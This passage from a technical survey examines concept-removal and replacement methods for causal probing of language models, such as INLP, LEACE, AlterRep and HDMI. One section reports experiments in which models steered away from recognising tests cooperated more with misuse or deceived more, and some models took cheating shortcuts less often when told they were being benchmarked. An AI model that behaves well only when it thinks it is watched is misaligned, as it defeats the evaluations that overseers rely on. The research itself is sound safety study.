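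Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. When the labels matched 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. At that point, changing the length of a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, a larger shift than before INLP. INLP had made the classifier depend on sentence length, which it had barely used before.

Kumar and colleagues report retraining only as a separate variation, so their main results concern how an existing model behaves. Some experiments on gender in biographies use retrained classifiers and so reveal little about this. However, the main experiments of Kumar and colleagues lack a control that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing, which counts a drop in accuracy as evidence only if it exceeds the drop from deleting random directions. This control would probably not have prevented the false conclusion,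 because the damage from INLP depended on how strongly the concept and the task correlated, and the damage from random deletion does not.

### Correlation and LEACE

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. LEACE and mean projection avoid the failure in the four-biography example. The average vectors are $(0, 2)$ for women and $(0, -2)$ for men, which differ only in the second coordinate, so both methods leave the occupation score unchanged.

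However, if two concepts are correlated across the whole dataset, removing one with LEACE can also change the other's coordinate. In the previous section's example, where most surgeons are men and most nurses are women, LEACE changes the occupation coordinate from $T$ to $T + 0.6Z$, where $Z$ is 1 for women and $-1$ for men.

Now suppose a classifier's logit margin for surgeon over nurse is $T$. Removing gender raises the margin for female surgeons from 1 to 1.6 and lowers it for male surgeons from 1 to 0.4. The measure of changed preference, $\delta$, is $-0.10$ for the women and 0.13 for the men. Someone who interpreted these numbers as effects of gender would conclude that the classifier favours men as surgeons, even though it does not use gender.

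This mistake is hard to notice because the result looks plausible. Whichever gender is more common in an occupation will appear to push the classifier towards that occupation. Jacovi and colleagues found this pattern in the five pairs of occupations that gender affected most. Hiding names and pronouns also weakened the preference for paralegal over attorney, which is separate evidence that such classifiers use gender. But the match between the direction of the effect and each occupation's gender balance adds little to that evidence, because it could also appear if the classifier did not use gender.

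LEACE does not always cause noticeable harm to correlated features. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used it to remove the source or language of documents from vectors that represent whole texts, to make documents on the same subject easier to match. They warn that if a document's content depends on its source, LEACE also alters the part of the vector that represents content. Yet in one multilingual search task, the share of searches that returned the right document first rose from 18% to 83%, and performance on other retrieval benchmarks did not fall. Small distortions may not matter much for search, but they matter more when testing what a classifier uses, because the entire result may be a small change in the margin.

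### What a correct deletion leaves behind

So far, the problem has been that the edit changes the wrong features. Even if we knew the right direction to delete, deleting it could still fail the usual check.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a made-up language model that predicts only two verbs. One axis of its representation encodes grammatical number, and the other encodes which verb comes next. The verb is "walk" 30% of the time, always in the plural, and "go" 70% of the time, always in the singular, as "goes".

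Deleting the number axis is the correct edit by construction. But the other axis still reveals the verb, and anyone who knows the verb also knows its number. The remaining information about number is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

This equals the original amount of information about number, so by this measure the deletion removed none of it. Reducing the figure to zero would require deleting the verb axis as well, and the model could then no longer distinguish "walk" from "go". LEACE would do this too, because the average vectors for singular and plural differ along both axes.

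Two premises of the causal argument therefore conflict. Researchers confirm that an edit removed the concept by checking that new probes fail, but the probes can fail only if the edit also removed every correlated feature they could have used instead.

### Recombining the parts of a vector

Guerner and colleagues propose a measure that does not penalise the correct deletion. They split each representation $h$ into a concept component $h_\parallel$, which lies along the directions to be deleted, and a non-concept component $h_\perp$, which is the rest. They then treat the two as if they were independent:

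$$q(h_\parallel, h_\perp) = p(h_\parallel)\,p(h_\perp)$$

Recombination means adding a concept component from one text to the non-concept component from another, then recording which words the model predicts from the combined vector. If the made-up model always chooses the word that fits both axes, its predictions change as follows.

| | walks | walk | goes | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
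| Probability after recombination | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Each verb is now singular 70% of the time, so knowing which verb it is doesn't help predict its number. Under this measure, the non-concept component contains zero bits of information about number, as it should after a correct deletion.

The measure also defines information about the concept differently than a probe's accuracy does. It is based on the grammatical number of the word the model predicts, not on what a separately trained classifier can learn from the vector.

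Guerner and colleagues evaluate a split with four ratios, each of which would ideally equal 1. In the formulas, $C$ is the concept value of the predicted word and $X$ is the word itself. $H$ is the whole representation, and $H_\parallel$ and $H_\perp$ are its two components. $I$ is the mutual information in the original data, and $I_q$ is the mutual information after recombination.

| Measure | Formula | What a high value means |
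|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $1 - I_q(C; H_\perp)/I(C; H)$ | The non-concept component contains little information about the concept |
| Encapsulation | $I_q(C; H_\parallel)/I(C; H)$ | The concept component contains most of the information about the concept |
| Stability | $I_q(X; H_\perp \mid C)/I(X; H \mid C)$ | The non-concept component keeps the other information about the next word |
| Containment | $1 - I_q(X; H_\parallel \mid C)/I(X; H \mid C)$ | The concept component contains little other information about the next word |

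Stability and containment are directly relevant to the premise that the edit removed nothing besides the concept. Both are calculated for words with the same concept value, so when the concept is grammatical number, whether a word is singular or plural cannot count as other information.

### Number in English and gender in French

Guerner and colleagues tested these measures on the grammatical number of English verbs in GPT-2 large and Llama 2, and on the gender of French adjectives in a smaller, French version of GPT-2. Searching directly for the split with the best scores would have taken too much computation, so they used LEACE to find a single direction for each concept.

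| Measure | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The stability scores favor concept removal. Deleting one direction for number removed almost none of the English models' other information about the next word. (Llama's score can exceed 1 because the ratio compares two different distributions.) The scores provide better evidence about side effects than a random control does, since they measure the information that remains after the edit.

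The containment scores are less reassuring, because they show that the deleted direction carried some information besides number, though the rest of the vector could apparently make up for its loss. The non-concept component also still had about a quarter of the information about number after the deletion. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether LEACE had found a direction distorted by correlated features or the models encode number partly in a nonlinear way.

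They also tested whether the concept component could control what the models wrote. For a context like "The kids", they kept the non-concept component, inserted concept components from singular or plural contexts, and checked whether the model preferred "walks" or "walk". Both English models chose the form that matched the inserted component almost as often as they had chosen the correct form before the intervention.

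The French experiment failed. Deleting the gender direction hardly reduced the model's accuracy at choosing between masculine and feminine adjectives. When the experimenters inserted a new gender component, the model chose the matching form less often than it had chosen the correct form after the deletion. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the French model's smaller size and more limited training data, and they report that smaller English versions of GPT-2 also did worse on number. If they are right, the failure is due more to this model's weak representation of gender than to a problem with the framework.

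Recombination produces vectors that may never occur when the model reads ordinary text, such as one for "walks" in the made-up model, where "walk" is always plural. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that the two components are probably never independent in practice. The method therefore deals with correlated features by relying more heavily on the premise that edited vectors are meaningful counterfactuals. The method's success in controlling English verbs suggests that the output layer can handle such vectors for number, but this has to be tested separately for each concept.

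### What random directions can rule out

If removing a concept harms a model's predictions much more than removing random directions does, we can rule out that the model is just sensitive to losing any part of its vectors. The harm could still come from losing a feature correlated with the concept.

Geometry explains why. In a space with $d$ dimensions, deleting one random direction removes on average $1/d$ of the squared length of any given feature's direction. With BERT's 768 dimensions, that is 0.13%. In the example with 200 surgeons and nurses, the average vectors for women and men differ along $(-0.6, 1)$. Deleting this direction with mean projection removes

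$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 1^2} \approx 26\%$$

of the squared length of the occupation direction, about 200 times as much as a random deletion in BERT would. A classifier that used only occupation would therefore respond far more to the removal of gender than to the control, and we would wrongly conclude that it used gender.

Matching the control to the edit in other ways does not help. Deleting random directions that account for the same share of the vectors' magnitude will still mostly miss the correlated feature. The control also cannot correct for where the edited vectors end up, which is why SAL did much more harm than LEACE despite deleting the same directions.

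A selective effect also does not prove that the concept itself mattered. When Jacovi and colleagues removed word overlap, the effect was almost entirely limited to the contrast between entailment and neutral, but the same pattern could appear if the removal also erased another feature that correlates with overlap and separates those two classes.

More informative controls target the correlated feature directly. Kumar and colleagues recommend running a removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept and checking that the classifier does not start using it. Researchers can also fit the edit on balanced data. If half the surgeons and half the nurses are women, LEACE changes only the gender coordinate, and the occupation classifier's margin stays at $T$. The version of LEACE that He and colleagues fit within each class also preserves this margin and does not need balanced data.

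These options require researchers to know which features correlate with the concept and to have labels for them. This is realistic for a classifier that chooses between two occupations. For a language model, researchers have no obvious way to list every feature that correlates with part of speech or gender, and they can rarely train a comparable model that does not use the concept.

### Suppressing a model's representation of being tested

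Correlated features also complicate safety tests of current language models. A model may behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has therefore inhibited directions associated with being tested and observed whether the models behaved worse. It publishes such results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

This is steering rather than projection. Steering typically moves a vector a fixed distance along a direction, regardless of how much of the concept it contained, whereas projection removes the component that is there. If every vector moves by the same amount, the differences between them remain, and a probe at that layer can still distinguish tests from ordinary use. But both methods involve similar causal reasoning and a similar risk of changing a correlated feature.

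thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's findings for that model. Inhibiting the directions modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model, but had limited effects on other evaluations. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a model whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026, responded similarly. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, it cooperated more with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the directions inhibited, its rates of misaligned behaviour were lower than those of Opus 4.6 without any steering.

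Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three directions. Deception and the omission of important facts increased slightly more than in previous models, though Anthropic still described the effect as modest.

One interpretation is that these models behave well partly because they judge that they are being tested, in which case they would be less safe in ordinary use. In the passage about Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests instead that assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, since a suspicious request looks like both a test and an attempt to cause harm. Steering the model away from recognising tests may also weaken its recognition of harm, but in ordinary use both would remain intact.

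The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fit this second interpretation fairly well, since the main change was in cooperation with misuse, where recognising a suspicious request matters most. The increase in deception in Opus 4.7 is harder to explain this way. Steering with a random direction of the same strength could show whether steering in general makes a model behave worse, but could not distinguish between the two interpretations. It would be more useful to check whether the same directions are active when real users attempt misuse outside any test. If they are, inhibiting them removes something the model would normally have in such cases.

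The effect has also varied between models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering sometimes increased misaligned responses in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect on them in Claude Opus 4.5, although both models became less likely to mention that they were being tested. A commenter on the post objects that steering may change several traits together, such as awareness of a test, willingness to say controversial things and awareness of what influences one's decisions. A model that doesn't mention a test could then have become less inclined to mention it, rather than less aware of it.

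Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an attempt to detect the model's awareness of being tested, using a tool that translates its internal vectors into sentences. In some conversations where the model behaved well and never mentioned a test, the translations indicated that it represented the situation as one. This is evidence that the model encoded the concept, but not that the concept caused the good behaviour.

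For the next version, Mythos 5.2, a judge model rated evaluation awareness as appearing to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the audited transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Changing the prompt avoids having to find the right direction inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. This is direct evidence that Fable 5.2 responds to being told about a test, at least in this environment. But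 the added line also draws attention to the model's behaviour, and that reminder alone might reduce cheating, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of believing that a test is taking place.

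## Removing a concept compared with replacing it

Even an edit that removed only grammatical number might not tell us how a model uses number, because the edited vector may not represent any possible sentence. The subject of "The boy opens the door" must be singular or plural, so we can't write a version without number and compare its vector with the edited one. If we replace singular with plural instead, we can tell from "The boys open the door" what the model should do. Replacement also fits Woodward's account of causes better, since an intervention sets a cause to one of its values, and "removed" is not a value of number.

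However, the objection isn't decisive, because text can leave a concept unspecified. "The sheep" may refer to one animal or several, so a model that has read only those words must choose between "is" and "are" without knowing the number. A biography can also avoid revealing gender. A vector with number removed could therefore represent uncertainty about number, though a projection isn't guaranteed to produce such a vector. The objection is harder to answer for part of speech when BERT can see the word, since no ordinary text makes it unclear whether "and" is a conjunction.

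### Moving a vector across the boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a method for replacing a concept. Their method, AlterRep, works as follows for a concept with two values:

1. Run INLP to get a series of probes, and scale their perpendicular directions $w$ to length 1.
2. Split the vector $h$ into its component along each direction and a remainder $h_N$, which is the vector that INLP would have kept.
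3. Give every component the sign that its probe associates with the desired value, multiply the components by a number $\alpha$, and add the remainder back.

The two possible results are

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w \qquad\text{and}\qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, a component on the incorrect side of its probe's boundary is reflected across the boundary, and a component on the correct side stays where it is. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the vector further from the boundary, and setting $\alpha$ to zero gives INLP.

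The INLP vector is always the midpoint between $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$. If the edit comes after the last layer, the logit margin is linear in the edited vector, so the margin after removal is the average of the margins after the two replacements. If every probe also classifies the original vector correctly and $\alpha$ is 1, removal changes the margin by exactly half as much as replacement, and both edits must lead to the same conclusion about whether the concept matters. The conclusions can differ when nonlinear layers follow the edit, because their output at the midpoint may resemble neither their output at $h^{+}$ nor their output at $h^{-}$. The missing counterfactual is therefore mainly a problem for edits at earlier layers.

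AlterRep inherits INLP's side effects. In the two-coordinate example, the plural word $(2, 1)$ has a singular counterpart at $(0, 1)$, with the same value of the other feature, $X_2$. With the direction of INLP's first probe and $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep moves the word to $(1, 2)$, which makes it singular but also doubles $X_2$. With $\alpha = 4$, the word moves to $(-0.5, 3.5)$, where the value for grammatical number, $X_1 - X_2$, is $-4$, although every real singular word has $-1$. Moving the word by the difference between the class means would have given $(0, 1)$.

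### Relative clauses and agreement

Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep on sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". The words "the officers love" form a relative clause, which describes the noun "skater". The verb "is" lies outside the clause and should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb's position as inside the clause, it should be more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

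They trained the probes on sentences generated from templates, with 4,800 for each of five types of relative clause. To guard against correlated features, they put all the verbs in the past tense, which hides number, and included control sentences with the same words outside a relative clause. They then masked "is" or "are" in other sentences, edited the vector at that position in one layer of BERT, and ran the remaining layers. The edit changed the vector along eight directions, with $\alpha = 4$.

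They measure error as the probability of the wrong verb divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are". If the correct verb is the fact and the wrong one is the foil, the increase in this error equals $\delta$, the measure of changed preference that Jacovi and colleagues use.

When the subjects of the clause and the main sentence differed in number, the error was about 8% before any edit. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12, while encoding it as outside lowered the error by up to two points, at layer 6. The low initial error left little room for improvement, but in the sentences where the model had originally preferred the wrong verb, the error fell by up to 16 points.

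Damage to the model does not easily explain a fall in errors, because damage would normally make predictions worse whichever value the edit encoded. The error also did not change significantly when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Editing ten random sets of directions caused very small changes that did not fit the researchers' predictions. With removal, researchers can usually predict only that a model will get worse, whereas with replacement they can predict which word it will favour and in which sentences.

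The probes detected relative clauses at every layer, but only the edits at layers 5 to 8 had the expected effect. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the types in partly the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that an edit with no effect is weaker evidence than one with an effect, which is also true of removal.

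Replacing a concept guarantees that it has a possible value, but not that this value fits the rest of the sentence, so the edited vector still does not correspond to a real sentence. In "The skater the officers love is happy", no grammatical reading puts "is" inside the relative clause, and the vectors for the other words still encode the original structure. This conflict may be one reason why the model still preferred the correct verb in most cases.

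### Following a probe's gradient

AlterRep can only use linear probes. Gradient-based replacement trains a small neural network as the probe and calculates how to change each coordinate of the vector to make the network predict the desired value. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every coordinate by the same amount $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde h = h - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_h\, \ell(z')\big)$$

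Here $\ell(z')$ is the probe's loss if the correct answer were the new value $z'$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and keeps each coordinate within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. AutoAttack combines several such searches.

These techniques come from research on how to fool image classifiers with tiny changes to the pixels, so an edit could change the probe's prediction without changing anything the language model uses. Researchers have to check the edit with a probe that wasn't used to make it.

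### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) designed such a check. They train *validation probes* on data that the editing method never receives, then apply them to the edited vectors. One probe predicts the concept that the edit targets, and another predicts a property that the edit should not change. They make the two properties independent in the probes' training data so that neither probe learns to rely on the other's property.

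They compare probabilities by total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. *Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's output $\hat P$ comes to the ideal. After replacement, the ideal $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. After removal, it is the uniform distribution $U$ over the concept's $k$ values:

$$c_{\text{replace}} = 1 - \text{TV}(\hat P, P^*) \qquad c_{\text{remove}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\text{TV}(\hat P, U)$$

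*Selectivity* compares the probe's output for the other property before the edit, $P_o$, with its output afterwards, $\hat P_o$:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{TV}(\hat P_o, P_o)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the largest possible distance from $P_o$. All three scores run from 0 to 1. Canby and colleagues combine completeness $c$ and selectivity $s$ into *reliability*, their harmonic mean $2cs/(c+s)$, which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero.

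The test uses Wikipedia sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The edits target the number of the subject, "boy", and should not affect the number of "keys". On the last layer of BERT, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, so after removal the validation probe still gave one of the two values, singular or plural, a probability of about 83% on average. FGSM had a completeness of 0.89 and a selectivity of 0.40.

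Canby and colleagues presented an early version at a 2024 workshop as *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, with "the Plight of Nullifying Interventions" in its subtitle. Their February 2025 preprint still concluded that removal was far less reliable than replacement and might not be an effective way to find out what a model uses.

Canby and colleagues dropped this conclusion from the abstract they published in December 2025. They now write that all the methods trade completeness against selectivity, and that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones. The scores for BERT had not changed, but they had added four models that predict the next word. The table gives each method's reliability on the last layer, at its best setting.

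| Method | Type | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
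| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

AlterRep is more reliable than both removal methods only on BERT. INLP is more reliable than AlterRep on all three Pythia models, and RLACE is more reliable than AlterRep on GPT-2. The earlier conclusion against removal therefore depended heavily on the choice of model.

Every nonlinear method in the table replaces the concept, so we can't tell how much of their advantage comes from being nonlinear and how much from replacing the concept rather than removing it. The table also omits LEACE, the linear removal method that changes vectors least. Canby and colleagues checked whether nonlinear validation probes had favoured the nonlinear edits. With linear validation probes, the methods ranked in much the same order on BERT and Pythia 160M.

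Selectivity here covers only the grammatical number of another noun. An edit could destroy information about tense or which verb comes next and still score perfectly. Guerner and colleagues' stability measure is broader because it covers all the other information the vector contains about the next word, besides the edited concept.

Canby and colleagues also found that more complete edits changed the models' choice of verb more often. This is partly because removal and replacement should have different effects. BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of the sentences before any edit. If it relies entirely on the subject's number, perfect removal should reduce its accuracy to about chance, and perfect replacement to nearly zero. A larger effect from replacement is therefore not evidence that replacement works better.

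### A uniform guess or the base rate

The completeness formula for removal assumes that a validation probe should give each value the same probability after the edit. Canby and colleagues argue that a probe should read what the model represents, and that a vector with grammatical number removed should not favour either value. They accept the *base rate*, meaning how common each value is in the data, as the target when the aim is to hide a protected attribute from new classifiers. Those classifiers train on the edited vectors, so they learn to output the base rate.

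The choice of target affects the completeness score. About 70% of the subjects in the test data are singular, so an edit that brought the probe's output exactly to the base rate would have a completeness of only 0.60. Yet the base rate seems a better target if we want to know what a model would predict if it didn't know whether the subject was singular or plural. For example, someone who has read only "The sheep" and knows that most subjects are singular should lean towards "is".

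Editing methods also differ in whether they give the more common value more weight. Suppose that singular vectors have the value $-1$ on an axis for grammatical number, plural vectors have 1, and 70% are singular. LEACE moves every vector to the overall mean, $-0.4$, which is closer to the singular value. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used in their hiring experiments would move every vector to the midpoint, 0.

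It is also doubtful that validation probes can judge such vectors, because the probes train only on unedited ones. Suppose two probes calculate the probability of "plural" as $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(10x)$, where $x$ is the position on the number axis and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both classify every unedited vector correctly. At $-0.4$, however, the first gives a probability of 40% and the second 2%, so LEACE's completeness is 0.80 when measured with the first probe and 0.04 with the second. No unedited vector lies in the gap between the two groups, so the training data does little to determine a probe's output there.

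Replacement has the opposite problem. Pushing a vector far beyond the boundary only makes the probe more confident, so completeness stays close to 1 even if the vector is more "singular" than any the model has produced. The comparison therefore favours replacement, which only has to move the vector anywhere on the correct side of the boundary, whereas removal has to hit a narrow target. Neither score penalises an edit for leaving the region of ordinary vectors, which the manifold constraint of Avitan and colleagues is meant to prevent.

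Canby and colleagues reasonably argue against training validation probes on edited vectors, because the language model's weights are fixed and cannot adapt to the edit either. But a probe and a model may still respond differently to an edited vector, even if neither was trained on one.

### The case for removal

Replacing a concept requires choosing a new value for it, whereas removing it gives one result for each word. The choice is easy for number, which has two values in English, but with 45 part-of-speech tags, each word has 44 alternatives. Knowing the effect of turning a noun into a verb may help little in predicting the effect of turning it into an adjective. Canby and colleagues suggest averaging completeness over all the alternatives. An average effect on predictions would be harder to interpret, since many of the alternatives make no sense in the sentence.

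Removal, unlike replacement, also tests how well the model would do without the information. Suppose one driver's speedometer has stopped working and another's shows half the true speed. The misled driver will probably speed, which shows that drivers rely on speedometers. But to learn how much a speedometer helps, we would have to watch the driver whose speedometer has stopped working. Similarly, a model given the wrong grammatical number may make more mistakes than one given no information about number, so the damage from replacement can overstate how much that information helps the model.

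Replacement is the better test for a contrastive question about cause, such as whether a model predicted "are" because the subject was plural rather than singular. Removal is more suitable for questions about access to information, such as whether a classifier could recognise nurses without information about gender, but only if the edited vectors represent uncertainty about the concept.

### One construction for both edits

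Recent work shows how closely the two kinds of edit are related. MUtE, the method by Saillenfest that also appeared in the comparison of occupation classifiers, learns a reversible map for each value of the concept. Each map $f_i$ transforms the vectors with value $i$ so that they have the same distribution as the transformed vectors of every other value. Applying the map removes the concept, and then reversing the map of another value $j$ replaces it:

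$$x \;\rightarrow\; f_i(x) \;\rightarrow\; f_j^{-1}\big(f_i(x)\big)$$

In the two-coordinate example, the map for plural words could subtract $(1, 0)$ and the map for singular words could add it. The plural word $(2, 1)$ then becomes $(1, 1)$, as with LEACE, and reversing the singular map takes $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, the correct counterpart. Removal has a clearer meaning here because a plural word and its singular counterpart share the same vector once grammatical number is removed, and that vector represents what they have in common.

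Infinitely many pairs of maps would make the distributions equal, but most would match words with the wrong counterparts. Saillenfest therefore prefers maps that mainly shift each class as a whole. The method first moves each class's median to the same point, then alternates between rotating the space and reshaping each coordinate until it follows a bell curve. It chooses the map for each vector by predicting the vector's class, so a misclassified vector moves in roughly the wrong direction.

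Saillenfest also turned replaced vectors back into text to check directly whether they correspond to a possible sentence. The test used 628 short biographies and vectors from a text encoder. After MUtE replaced gender, 85% of the gendered words, such as "he" and "her", matched the new gender. Shifting vectors by the difference between the class means matched 46% of these words to the new gender, and a more flexible linear method matched 65%. Swapping the gender words in the biographies' text, then encoding and decoding it, gave 98%, so the decoder caused few of these failures.

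The decoded text also shows side effects. In one biography, a man studied at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and at the University of South Carolina. The edit made the pronouns female, but it also moved the college to South Carolina and attributed the doctorate to an "Eric University" in Pennsylvania. MUtE's texts overlapped less with the originals than the linear methods' texts did. Saillenfest attributes this difference to the linear methods changing too little. That is probably partly right, but the changes to the colleges have nothing to do with gender. These experiments do not test which concepts a language model uses for its predictions.

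### Moving towards another word

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid training a probe for the edit at all. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), takes a word that the model favours, such as "is" after "The key", and a word that would fit the other value, "are". It then moves the vector in small steps that raise the logit of "are" relative to that of "is". At the last layer, each step has the same direction:

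$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

This is the contrastive direction with "are" as the fact and "is" as the foil. Khorasani and colleagues prove that no other move of the same length adds more to the logit margin of "are" over "is". A move chosen only to raise the logit of "are" can reduce this margin, because it may raise the logit of "is" more.

They scored the method with validation probes on the same collection of agreement sentences that Canby and colleagues used. The table shows completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order.

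| Method | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94, 0.81, 0.87 | 0.93, 0.85, 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95, 0.65, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.32, 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58, 0.33, 0.42 | 0.44, 1.00, 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54, 0.41, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.53, 0.61 |

HDMI has the highest reliability on both models. FGSM does much worse than in the published tests by Canby and colleagues, where its reliability was above 0.9 on every model except BERT. It also does worse than AlterRep on Llama. The advantage of nonlinear edits may therefore depend on the model, or on how well researchers train the probes and choose the size of the edit.

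HDMI is designed to change the prediction, so its high reliability does not make it a good test of what a model relies on. Adding $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ to the final vector favours "are" whether the model had chosen "is" because of the subject's number, a nearby noun or a memorised phrase. The validation probe does show that moving towards "are" also makes the vector look as if the subject were plural, but a probe at that position may simply detect which verb form the model is about to produce. AlterRep and INLP find their directions from labels for the concept, without using the model's predictions, so any effect on the prediction is a finding of the experiment rather than a result of the method's design.

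## Checking removal against known causal effects

Validation probes test whether an edit changed the vectors as intended, but not whether the resulting change in predictions is a good estimate of the concept's effect. For some concepts, researchers can measure the effect separately by rewriting a text so that only the concept changes and running the unedited model on both versions. They then compare the difference in predictions with the estimate from concept removal.

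### The effect of a concept in the text

Let $x_c$ be a text in which the concept has the value $c$, let $x_{c'}$ be the same text rewritten to have the value $c'$, and let $f$ give the model's output probabilities. The effect of the change on this text is

$$\Delta(x) = f(x_{c'}) - f(x_c)$$

The average effect is the mean of $\Delta(x)$ over many texts. It can be zero even if the concept affects the prediction for every text. Suppose that changing "he" to "she" raises the probability of "nurse" by ten percentage points in half of a set of biographies and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. The average effect is then zero, so explaining a single prediction requires the individual effect.

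Usually only one of the two texts exists, and someone has to write the other. Templates such as "[name] feels excited" make this easy but cover little of real language. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) instead edits real Spanish sentences. Its algorithm changes the gender or number of a noun, then uses the sentence's grammatical structure to find and change the articles and adjectives that must agree with it. "El programador talentoso" becomes "La programadora talentosa", and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

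Some of the edited sentences are odd, such as one about a man giving birth to six babies, but they break the usual link between gender and the surrounding words. Probes that predicted gender from sentence vectors scored above 90% on the original data but only around 60% once the data included the edited sentences, so much of their success had come from correlated features. Amini and colleagues argue that editing representations can't give the same assurance that only the intended property has changed.

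### Retraining a model to forget

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, made one of the first comparisons between edited texts and edited representations. Their method continues BERT's original training with two extra tasks. One is to predict the concept whose effect they want to measure, and the other is to predict a *control concept*, a correlated property that the model should keep. The training loss is

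$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

Because of the minus sign, BERT is trained to make the concept hard to predict, while the probe for the concept is still trained to predict it. The number $\lambda$ is the weight on forgetting. Feder and colleagues then train a new classifier on the altered BERT and compare its outputs with the original classifier's.

Unlike a projection, CausaLM changes weights throughout the model, so it is not limited to linear removal. It also explicitly protects the control concepts, but the researcher has to know which concepts to protect. Its estimate compares two separately trained classifiers, so it is weaker evidence of what the original classifier relied on.

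One of their tests used sentences about people's moods, built from 42 templates. They changed a person's gender by swapping names and pronouns, and race by swapping names alone. The table gives the total absolute change in the class probabilities, averaged over sentences, so opposite changes do not cancel.

| Concept | Correlation with mood in the data | Effect from edited texts | CausaLM | INLP |
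|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strongest tested | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strongest tested | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are close to the effects from edited texts, while INLP's are much too large. The INLP estimates for race are also nearly the same in both rows, although the actual effect is about 25 times as large in the second. They therefore barely indicate whether the classifier had learned to use race.

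Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates effects because it does not protect the control concepts. This can't be the whole explanation for race, where the control was gender. Changing gender had an effect of only 0.086, so accidentally removing gender information could hardly raise the estimate for race to 0.591. INLP may have damaged information about the moods. Feder and colleagues also used INLP's default classification algorithm for the edited vectors, so some of the difference may come from comparing two kinds of classifier.

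### Restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a larger test built from text written by people. Paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change how each one described the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into criticism, or remove any mention of the food. Five people then rated each of the 15,089 texts, including the originals, from one to five stars.

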